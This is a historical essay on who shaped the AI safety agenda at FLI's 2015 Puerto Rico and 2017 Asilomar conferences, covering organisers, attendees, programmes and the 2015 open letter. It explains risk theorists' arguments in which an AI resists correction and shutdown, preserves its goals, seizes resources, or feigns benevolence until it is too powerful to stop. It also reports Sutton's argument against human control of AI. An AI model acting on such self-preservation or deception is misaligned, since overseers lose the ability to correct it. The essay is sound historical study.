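# The 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar conferences on AI: who set the agenda

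## Machine learning and AI risk thinking before 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit, held an invitation-only conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Two years later it held another at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The meetings brought together people who were building AI systems, including the founders of the London company DeepMind, and people who had been writing about AI catastrophe for years. The first led to an open letter, a research agenda and a grant programme that Elon Musk mostly paid for. The second produced 23 principles on AI research, ethics and long-term risk. Very few people then worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, so a small number of participants could plausibly decide what the field would work on. It is unclear whether machine learning researchers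 gained a real say in that decision or mainly lent their standing to concerns that others had already framed.

### Why expectations moved between 2012 and 2014

Machine learning (ML) means building systems that learn a task from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights and passes on the results. To train a network to recognise objects, programmers feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and have the computer adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a great many times, without specifying what the network should look for. The core ideas date from the mid-1980s. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman explained in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that these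 ideas had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and that many researchers had meanwhile moved on to other methods.

Neural networks returned to favour through the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which teams wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winners scored 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a deep network with 60 million weights and got 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). By 2014 the best error rate was 6.7%. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, one team did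 in 2012, and nearly every entry was one by 2014.

DeepMind extended the method from recognising things to choosing actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (December 2013), by Mnih and colleagues at the company, described a program that learned to play 1980s video games through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The program took in the raw pixels of the screen, chose joystick moves, stored what happened, and adjusted its network on random samples of that stored play. It went from pixels to actions without a hand-crafted description of the game, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts as the major achievement.

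On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind. Press reports put the price at $400 million to $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). DeepMind had about 50 employees and sold no products. Much of the public evidence of its progress came from one paper covering seven games, as Kopytoff (2014) noted in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*. Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook also had large AI efforts.

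These advances changed researchers' sense of the field's pace, though none came near human-level AI. Selman thought machine perception mattered most. For fifty years people had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that the programs would "somehow" get visual and audio input. Now that machines could provide it, many of those older techniques became usable. He reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, but no consensus about what to do.

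### The argument for catastrophe

Most of the writers who argued before 2015 that advanced AI could cause catastrophe ("risk theorists") worked at or near two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the leading voice at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Each institute had a budget of about $1 million a year by 2015, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and MIRI's work used much more formal logic and philosophy than ordinary machine learning did.

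*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine clever enough to improve its own design could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in ability that leaves people far behind. Yudkowsky and his colleagues distinguished this from stories of robot rebellion. They expected such a machine to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. People need scarce resources to live, and a very powerful system with some other goal would have other uses for those resources.

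Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument its philosophical structure. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody should assume that a highly intelligent machine will share human goals. Its goal might be to maximise the number of paperclips. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final one. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has reason to stay in existence, prevent changes to its goal and gather resources, because each helps it make more paperclips. Together, the theses imply that an innocent-sounding goal gives a capable system reason to resist correction and take what people depend on, even if it misunderstands no one. GiveWell described the danger as intense pursuit of the precise but flawed goal that the system's designers gave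 it.

The speed of AI self-improvement matters to the argument because it determines whether people can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that each improvement makes the system a better AI researcher, but that returns diminish because the easiest improvements come first. They thought rapid improvement was more likely. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware by the time somebody solves it to run many fast copies of the system. They also warned that an unsafe system might pretend to be benevolent until it was too powerful to stop.

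Several steps here are open to doubt. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and Bostrom said it does not establish which are easy to build. GiveWell found the argument plausible overall but listed other uncertainties. The system would need very broad competence and would have to work as an agent that ranks actions by their expected results, but other kinds of AI might come first. Progress might also be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

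This argument also did not fit well with the daily work of machine learning. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about a system's motivations, partly because code runs on an almost perfectly deterministic chip. They gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, where someone inspecting the program might see that it searches for winning positions. Nobody could identify a goal in that way from the 60 million weights of the Toronto network. An ML-grounded view of AI risk, based on how people build learning systems and how those systems fail, would have started with this difficulty.

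The risk theorists did consider learning, though. In the same 2010 paper they suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people and asking them questions, an approach called value learning. AI academics came to it separately. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, had worked since 1998 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, trace the method to that work and to a paper Russell wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000. So we can't tell from the subject alone whether a later paper on value learning continued the risk theorists' idea or the academics'.

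### What AI academics had already concluded

The AI field had examined the question under its own leadership before FLI held its first conference. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Selman as co-chair. AAAI's published list has 25 members, among them the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and Andrew Ng. It does not include anyone from MIRI or FHI, or Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun or Yoshua Bengio, the best-known advocates of neural networks.

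The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the site FLI would choose eight years later. The place and purpose recalled a 1975 meeting there at which biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The relevant subgroup proposed outreach to inform the public of the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", and wanted to return attention to nearer problems. Other subgroups took up several of these, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability. The panellists also saw value in research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" as a basis for technical work. The co-chairs saw little of the urgency of 1975. Biologists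 then had faced very fast developments, whereas AI researchers in 2009, three years before the Toronto result, openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

The scepticism was not unanimous. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on pace and control, whose doubts the interim report recorded, but he told a fellow computer scientist that machines would definitely outthink humans eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. According to the blog post *The Singularity* (2009), he thought this would happen through a computer that "boot straps itself to a better self", which is close to Good's idea.

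People outside the field raised the question the panel took up, but the academics decided how to answer it. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said the field would eventually have had to make some statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati". Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. AAAI's terms of reference cite Good and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, but do not mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

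Early in 2014, Horvitz followed the panel by proposing a hundred-year programme of studies to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz 2014) set out eighteen topics, including loss of control. Horvitz thought loss of control worth studying even if the fears were unwarranted, because research might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible. Under a separate heading, he asked whether systems could recognise that they did not know enough to act, and turn to people for help. This was a safety question grounded in machine learning, and he raised it before the Puerto Rico meeting in work that drew little on the risk theorists. Russell and colleagues later presented the 2015 research priorities as a "natural continuation" of efforts like the AAAI panel. The priorities may really have grown out of such efforts, or Russell and colleagues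 may have cited them to make the priorities look more respectable.

### A book, public warnings and a new institute

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the risk theorists' case to a much wider audience. A review from that July, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), found hardly any difference between the book's treatment of orthogonality and his earlier paper's. Famous people soon raised the alarm too. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, named Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and described their fear as one of "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". The risk theorists had spent years denying that this was their point, so machine learning researchers who learned of the subject from newspapers had some reason to dismiss it.

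FLI dates its own founding to 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, had ties to both FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he funded the Puerto Rico conference, according to the Cambridge centre's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The newspaper DNA India also named him among DeepMind's backers. Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of its deal to buy DeepMind, according to sources cited in The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014). Stuart Armstrong of FHI welcomed the board within days, the Oxford Martin School reported. Some AI developers and risk theorists therefore had links before the Puerto Rico conference, although most of the machine learning field had none.

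### Two readings of the conferences

On the agenda-setting reading, the conferences gave ML researchers real influence over which safety problems people named, funded and studied, while on the legitimacy reading they mainly used those researchers' standing to make concerns that risk theorists had already framed more credible. We would expect the conferences to have had different lasting effects under each reading.

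| Record | If ML researchers set the agenda | If they mainly lent legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | They come in numbers, give talks and help to shape the programme | A few eminent names attend a programme that others designed |
| Texts | Drafts change at their request, and failures of learning systems take up much of the space | The risk theorists' topics survive in milder words above a list of famous signatures |
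| Grants | ML researchers judge proposals, and money goes to problems they chose | Money goes to the risk theorists' institutes, or to ML groups for problems taken from their writings |
| Later research | ML-grounded safety work grows, with people, money or ideas that trace back to the meetings | The risk theorists' programme continues with a better reputation, and ML-grounded work is scarce or starts elsewhere |

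Applying these tests takes some judgement because the two groups overlap. Russell was an established AI academic who shared much of Bostrom's concern. The case that ML researchers set the agenda is much stronger if he counts as one of them than if he counts as a risk theorist. Signatures are also ambiguous. GiveWell, whose staff attended the 2015 conference, could not tell how far the open letter's signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. A signature is good evidence that someone lent their reputation to the letter, but not that they influenced its contents.

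The last row of the table is also hard to interpret, because safety research by ML researchers might have grown after 2015 even if FLI had never held a conference. Deep learning was advancing quickly, and Horvitz already had his programme at Stanford. Growth alone therefore supports neither reading. It needs a traceable link to the conferences, such as a grant, a collaboration that began at one of the meetings, or an author who credits them.

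Both readings could be partly true, and one could have led to the other. If well-known names made AI safety a respectable subject for doctoral students and cautious funders, the people who then entered the field would mostly have had machine learning training and would have picked problems they knew how to work on. In that case, the risk theorists' topics should be prominent in the texts of 2015, and ML-grounded problems should take over in the research of the following years.

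## Who organised, attended and spoke at the two conferences

The first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 to lunchtime on Monday 5 January. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee had eleven members. Three were the founders of DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The others from AI were Horvitz and Selman, who had led the AAAI panel of 2009; Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; and Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Two members came from outside AI: the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark,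 a co-founder of FLI. Nobody on the committee worked for MIRI or FHI.

Jaan Tallinn, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) provided the funding and organisational support. Tallinn had co-founded both organisations and, according to his conference biography, also gave money to MIRI and FHI. Four of the seven local organisers were FLI's other co-founders. A fifth, János Kramár, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in 2010 and had run two MIRI-affiliated workshops in Boston in 2014. With the conference in mind, MIRI wrote a series of papers setting out its technical agenda, according to its *An Astounding Year* (2015).

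The risk theorists had no seat on the committee, but they had a sympathetic funder, sympathetic hosts and papers to distribute. The three DeepMind seats are weaker evidence of independent representation for ML researchers than they look. Legg had written his doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and Tallinn had backed DeepMind. The DeepMind members built learning systems, but unlike most ML researchers, they had taken the catastrophe argument seriously for years.

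Another reason a seat on the committee doesn't prove influence is that a member may have spent weeks working on the programme or only agreed to the use of their name. Horvitz and Norvig appear in neither of the attendance records that FLI published for Puerto Rico, though they may have done a lot by email.

### What the Puerto Rico programme put together and kept apart

The programme had five three-hour sessions, each typically made up of a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel. Saturday morning was for overview talks on the conference's four themes, and Saturday afternoon was about the economic effects of AI. Sunday morning was about how and when human-level AI might come, Sunday afternoon about the intelligence explosion, and Monday morning about law and ethics. The intelligence explosion, the risk theorists' central subject, therefore got one of the five sessions and a share of the overview,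 and economics and law each got as much time.

Seven of the seventeen people who gave talks were AI or ML researchers: Hassabis, Russell, Selman, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Michael Osborne of Oxford, and Dileep George, co-founder of the company Vicarious. Bostrom was the only speaker from MIRI or FHI. Yudkowsky sat on a panel but gave no talk.

On Sunday morning, Hassabis, George and Mitchell spoke. In their note on that session, the organisers left questions about what would happen, whether machines would have goals, and ethics until the afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk then spoke in the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", followed by a panel of Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and Vinge. The session description included questions about likely outcomes, a "containment problem" and whether "friendly AI",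 Yudkowsky's term for AI that is reliably good for people, was possible.

Taken at face value, this arrangement made the people who built AI the authorities on whether and when it would arrive, and left the question of what would then go wrong to a session framed in the risk theorists' vocabulary. That is roughly what we would expect on the legitimacy reading. If ML researchers had designed the day around their own idea of safety, the programme would probably have included a session on how learning systems fail, but it had none. The split also had a practical reason, since a panel on timelines easily turns into an argument about doom, and postponing that argument keeps it from taking over the discussion of timelines.

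Mitchell's talk, *Raising a Computer*, described NELL, a program that had been reading the web continuously since January 2010 and had collected 90 million candidate beliefs. It learned by training many linked reading tasks together, so that each constrained the others, and by inferring facts it had not yet read. Mitchell listed goals, self-reflection and a body among the things NELL lacked, and he planned to supply them. His slides don't mention risk, although the afternoon was to be about machines that set their own goals.

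In *Working towards human-level intelligence*, George first criticised many current methods as "inscrutable, black box classifiers" that need enormous numbers of examples, and argued for designs drawn from the neocortex. He gave the fundamental research problems no chance of being solved within five years, a small chance within five to ten, and better than even odds within ten to twenty. He then argued that an intelligence explosion would limit itself, because reprocessing the same data cannot increase the information in it (a result known as the data processing inequality) and new data arrives only as fast as the world produces it. As an example, he asked how long a superhuman AI with no knowledge of gravity or orbits would take to discover that the Earth goes round the Sun in 365 days, which would presumably require observations over much of a year.

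This is a real objection that comes from thinking about learning. The limit it describes does slow any discovery that depends on watching a slow process. But the inequality limits how much information a body of data contains, not how much more a better reasoner could get out of data people already have. An AI could become dangerous well before it ran out of things to infer from the existing scientific literature. The argument deserved a hearing from the people it was aimed at, and George made it in a session that was not supposed to cover the subject.

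In the overview talks, too, AI researchers and risk theorists drew on each other's material. Russell presented most of the risk theorists' case in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* on the first morning, a day before Bostrom spoke. He covered Good's intelligence explosion, the paperclip example and instrumental goals. He also made a point more typical of AI textbooks, that when a designer leaves some human values out of the objective, the optimal policy often pushes those values to extremes.

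Russell's remedies came from AI research and included a formal theory of agents, which could be used to answer questions such as whether a given system can change its own goals. Another was inverse reinforcement learning, extended to a cooperative version in which the machine starts out very uncertain about what people want. If the machine is also averse to risk, this uncertainty makes it explore cautiously. He admitted that people are inconsistent and that their values differ, but noted that even machines well short of human intelligence would need to learn values. He wanted the field to treat control as part of its own job, as fusion researchers treat containment.

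Sutton, one of the most senior ML researchers present, used his overview talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, to reject the premise that AI must stay under human control. He put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will because of coercion, and told his audience that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He warned that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. Instead, he wanted people to share power with AIs through legal, political and cultural arrangements, and to accept that conventional humans would matter less. One can think this reckless, and it assumes that AIs will have wills of their own, which Russell's talk did not need to assume.

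On the Sunday afternoon, Selman spoke about the intelligence explosion and focused on a question from one of his slides, "How to involve AI research community". He thought the comparison with the 1975 recombinant DNA meeting failed because those experiments had posed immediate dangers that physical containment could reduce. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred safeguards, either provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. He credited Russell with "Friendly AI by design".

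Selman's heading fits the legitimacy reading, since it implies that AI researchers still had to be brought in. His proposals fit the other reading, because he offered verification, an established branch of computer science, as research his colleagues could do without first accepting that an intelligence explosion was likely. The slides suggest that risk theorists defined much of the problem in Puerto Rico, and that AI academics were already restating it in terms of their own methods.

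### Sorting the participants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the meeting as a gathering of the world's leading AI builders. Its booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), covers 77 people and makes it possible to check that description. The table counts each person once, based on their main job in January 2015 rather than their opinions, and uses the programme where a biography does not mention an employer. The deep learning row includes DeepMind's founders and researchers and anyone else who worked mainly on neural networks. The risk theory row includes staff and founders of MIRI, FHI and CSER, except Tallinn, who is counted as a funder. Google employees who did not do research are counted under business.

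| Group | People | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 5 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever of Google |
| Other AI and ML | 25 | Academics such as Mitchell, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Sutton; doctoral students; the founders of Vicarious |
| Risk theory | 12 | Five people from MIRI, five from FHI, two from CSER |
| Economics and law | 7 | Brynjolfsson and four others on economics; the law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck |
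| Funders and business | 13 | Musk, Tallinn, investors, four non-research staff of Google |
| Organisers and other scholars | 15 | Four FLI co-founders, plus philosophers, psychologists, physicists and others |

AI and ML researchers made up 30 of the 77, or 39%, and outnumbered the risk theorists by five to two, so they were present in the numbers that the agenda-setting reading requires. But few of the 30 worked on deep learning, and the table's count of five is generous. Suleyman was a founder rather than a researcher, and Orseau's biography describes a search for a practical theory of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like range. Sutskever, who had been part of the Toronto team that won ImageNet in 2012, is the only one of the five whose biography gives neural networks as his research subject.

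Several people could go in more than one row. Paul Christiano counts under AI because he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, with prizes for work on algorithms and learning theory, but he also blogged about AI and philanthropy, and within months MIRI was reporting joint work with him. Legg fits with deep learning because of his employer and with the risk theorists because of his doctoral subject. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning at Stanford, is not counted as a risk theorist because his 2015 biography describes research on probability and program analysis. He later became known for safety research, but classifying him by that work would mix the outcome of the conferences into the record of who attended.

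The tally would be 24 AI and ML researchers to 24 risk theorists under a looser rule, one that also counted people as risk theorists if they had earlier ties to those institutes or had worked on superintelligence. This rule would move six people out of the AI rows: Christiano, Legg, Russell, Shanahan (who had just finished a book on the technological singularity), Russell's student Nicholas Hay, and Bill Hibbard (who had written on ethical AI). It would also bring in six from other rows: Tallinn, Vinge, Kramár, the economist Robin Hanson (also an FHI associate), Bostrom's Oxford colleague Toby Ord, and Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI's forerunner.

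Both rules are valid, and AI researchers were a large presence in San Juan under either. Under the looser one, though, they seem much less like a separate group that FLI had to win over. The people who had standing in AI and already shared the worry were also disproportionately prominent. Russell, Shanahan and Legg were all on the committee and in the programme.

The booklet's attendance list doesn't include Hinton, LeCun or Bengio. It doesn't show whether FLI invited them, so their absence isn't evidence of a snub by either side. The most eminent academic advocates of deep learning therefore took no part in the discussions that preceded the research agenda. OpenAI did not exist yet, but Musk and Sutskever, who both attended, were among its co-founders that December.

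The exact number of participants is uncertain. The caption to FLI's group photograph lists 79 people, seven of whom have no biography, including the writer Sam Harris and JB Straubel of Tesla. Five people with biographies are not in the caption: Hay, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, Betsy Masiello of Google and the investor Luke Nosek. Together the two records contain 84 names, but a biography may belong to somebody who cancelled. FLI's end-of-year newsletter, *2015* (Conn, 2015), gave a figure of about 80, which is probably as close as anyone can get.

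### Asilomar, January 2017

For the second gathering, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held two events. The first was a workshop for recipients of its research grants, with talks on 4 and 5 January 2017. The second was a larger conference, Beneficial AI 2017, which ran from the evening of 5 January until lunchtime on 8 January. FLI said the conference's purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". It brought a draft list of principles that had already been revised after a survey of attendees.

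Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists seven members of the scientific committee: Brynjolfsson, Horvitz, Norvig, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Tegmark. All seven had served on the 2015 committee, which also included Shanahan and the three DeepMind founders. Neither committee had a member from MIRI or FHI. The sponsors in 2017 were Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and Alexander Tamas, after whom a research fellowship at FHI had been named.

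Attendance roughly doubled at Asilomar. Conn's photo caption and list of people not in the photograph contain 156 names, plus one person marked only with a question mark. They omit Hassabis, who gave a talk, and Rao Kambhampati of AAAI, who was listed for a panel. Adding these two from the programme brings the total to 158. IIIM's *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), from an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives a figure of 150. Of the 84 people named in connection with Puerto Rico, 48 also came to Asilomar. Horvitz was on the committee but is again missing from the attendance record.

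Many of the newcomers in 2017 worked on deep learning, the most obvious gap in 2015. LeCun came from Facebook, Bengio from Montreal and Andrew Ng from Baidu, although Hinton is still not listed. Ian Goodfellow, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine are on the list of attendees missing from the photograph. University researchers in the programme included Russell, Anca Dragan, Percy Liang, Stefano Ermon, Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich. The programme also listed five people from DeepMind, one of them jointly with FHI: Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jan Leike. In Puerto Rico, only Hassabis and Legg had spoken or sat on a panel for DeepMind. OpenAI, then thirteen months old, had four people in the 2017 programme: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Catherine Olsson and Christiano.

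The risk theorists also became more visible, even as the ML contingent grew. MIRI had four people in the Asilomar programme, one of them jointly representing a centre at Berkeley, and FHI had three, counting Leike. In 2015, each institute had one. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its co-founders had given talks or joined panels.

Some people had moved to new organisations by 2017. Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, now worked at DeepMind. Christiano had gone to OpenAI, and Owain Evans, a doctoral student at MIT in 2015, was at FHI. Moves like these make it much harder to sort the 2017 attendees into ML and safety researchers by employer, because the two kinds of job had begun to overlap.

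The programme also changed. In Puerto Rico, the session on human-level AI had postponed questions about goals and ethics. The corresponding session at Asilomar covered how to make future systems more robust, "so that they do what we want without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked". Hassabis, LeCun and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the talks, and Bengio and Dragan joined the panel. Safety was now part of the session for AI builders, in language closer to engineering than to philosophy. Not every machine learning talk was about safety. Bengio (2017) explained attention, in which a network assigns a weight to each position in its input to focus on some parts more than others, and described its uses in reasoning, memory and translation.

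The superintelligence session followed that afternoon, with talks by Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn. It ended with a panel on the technical research agenda and what researchers could do now. The 2015 conference had no equivalent panel. The panellists were Amodei, Legg, Krakovna, Ermon, Richard Mallah of FLI and Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares was the only one from the older institutes, and four of the other five worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Stanford. This panel is the best evidence in either programme for the agenda-setting reading, because it was explicitly about what to work on and most of its members were ML researchers.

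The workshop was similarly mixed. Its sessions covered value learning, verification and safe self-modification, and control and the handling of uncertainty. Russell, Rossi and Evans spoke on value learning, while Dietterich, Veloso, Liang and Christiano spoke in the session on control and uncertainty. Yet one panel debated whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none, a question risk theorists had long asked about an intelligence explosion. Amodei, Leike and Liang sat with Yudkowsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler on another panel, about what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence. The featured talks came from people FLI had funded, so the workshop is better evidence of whom FLI had chosen to fund than of what ML researchers in general found interesting.

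FLI was only partly responsible for the better turnout, because the field of AI had also changed between the meetings. In San Juan, Sutton had shown a trend line that projected a computer world champion at Go in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, in March 2016. OpenAI had been founded with safety as part of its stated mission. Researchers who might have ignored an invitation in 2014 had more reason to accept one in 2016, whoever sent it. The committee had lost its DeepMind members just as ML researchers became more prominent in the programme, which suggests that committee seats were never a good measure of ML researchers' influence.

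### What the confidentiality rules leave out

FLI barred the press from the Puerto Rico meeting and said it ran under "Chatham House Rules". The standard rule lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was there. FLI instead published the attendees' names and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. That promise was stricter than the standard rule, which would have let people report the arguments anonymously. Historians therefore have a good record of who attended but very little of what they said to one another.

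Thirteen of the 17 Puerto Rico speakers, all but Calo, Musk, Vladeck and Hassabis, let FLI post their slides. The slides leave out the spoken argument and the replies. There is no record of the panels, where Yudkowsky faced Legg and Shanahan, or of the breakout sessions on the beach, which filled more than two hours on each of the two full days. If an ML researcher persuaded FLI to add a topic to the research agenda, or dropped an objection after a conversation with Bostrom, it could well have happened there.

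Asilomar had a "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreement, under which FLI posted slides and videos with the speaker's approval. Far more became public than after Puerto Rico, including recordings of most of the panels. Legg's talk on superintelligence at Asilomar and Hassabis's talk on human-level AI in Puerto Rico did not become public. The public record of what DeepMind's founders said at the two conferences is therefore mostly Hassabis's talk at Asilomar and the recorded panels there.

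## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

On 11 January 2015, six days after the Puerto Rico conference ended, FLI published a short open letter and attached a longer document on research priorities. Little of the discussion in San Juan is public, so these two texts are the best evidence of what the participants were willing to agree on.

### What people put their names to

In the four-paragraph letter, Russell and colleagues described recent successes such as speech recognition and image classification, wrote that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". By this they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They presented the 2009 AAAI panel as a precedent.

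The letter refers to dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and gives no examples. It does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", or mention machines escaping human control. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow, regulate or stop AI research, and did not promise to do any safety work themselves. A researcher who thought Bostrom was wrong could sign in good conscience, as long as they believed somebody should work on reliability.

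The letter gained signatures quickly. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 on the day of release, and the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) reports hundreds three days later. When AAAI's quarterly, AI Magazine, printed the letter from Russell and colleagues in its Winter 2015 issue, the editor put the total at nearly 7,000. As of 2026, FLI's page shows 11,251. (The same page dates the letter 28 October 2015, which can't be right, since CSER and the press reported it in January.) The magazine's editor found filmmakers, philosophers and health-care professionals among the signatories, so the total is poor evidence of what AI researchers thought.

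Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and the three founders of DeepMind all signed the letter. So did senior figures from the rest of machine learning, including Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich, Christopher Bishop of Microsoft, and Leslie Pack Kaelbling, who founded the field's main journal. The signatures of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio gave FLI the backing of the deep learning establishment, which had been largely absent from the conference.

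The earliest names on the letter fall into groups. AI academics and the founders of AI companies come first, then investors, and then the staff of MIRI and FHI, with Bostrom 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. The magazine's editor says these names are in the order in which people signed, but the grouping makes it seem more likely that FLI arranged them. Anyone who stopped reading after thirty names would have thought the letter was almost entirely the work of AI researchers, which is what we would expect if the legitimacy reading is right.

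### The short-term and long-term halves

Russell and colleagues divided the priorities document into short-term and long-term research. The short-term half begins with economics, law and ethics. They wanted economists to forecast which jobs automation would take over and in what order, and to study policies such as a basic income. They wanted lawyers and ethicists to work on privacy, on liability for self-driving cars, and on whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. They remarked that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

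The remaining short-term research is technical, and it comes under four headings that return in the long-term half.

| Heading | The engineer's question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving things about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Finding requirements that have unwanted consequences | Giving a very capable system the right values |
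| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intrusions and malware | Containing a system that might itself be the attacker |
| Control | I built it wrong, so can I fix it? | Handing control of a car back to its driver | Building systems that do not resist being shut down |

The long-term half is about systems that would learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues asked readers to accept only that the probability of such systems was not negligible, and did not claim that they were likely to arrive soon. They compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

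The insurance comparison suited an audience that disagreed about timing, because it gave the doubters a reason to support the work anyway. Its weakness is that an insurer agrees in advance to pay for the damage, whereas research done decades early, on a kind of machine nobody has built, may be useless when the machine arrives.

### How a verified system can still fail

Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a formal specification. Programmers had already done this for seL4, a complete operating-system kernel. AI systems are harder to verify because their designers only partly know the environment the systems will work in, and systems that learn are harder still to verify.

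Mathematicians can guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule a program has learned will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. Russell and colleagues objected that such guarantees mostly apply to unrealistic settings, such as data drawn independently from one unchanging source, and that even there they require "prohibitively large" samples.

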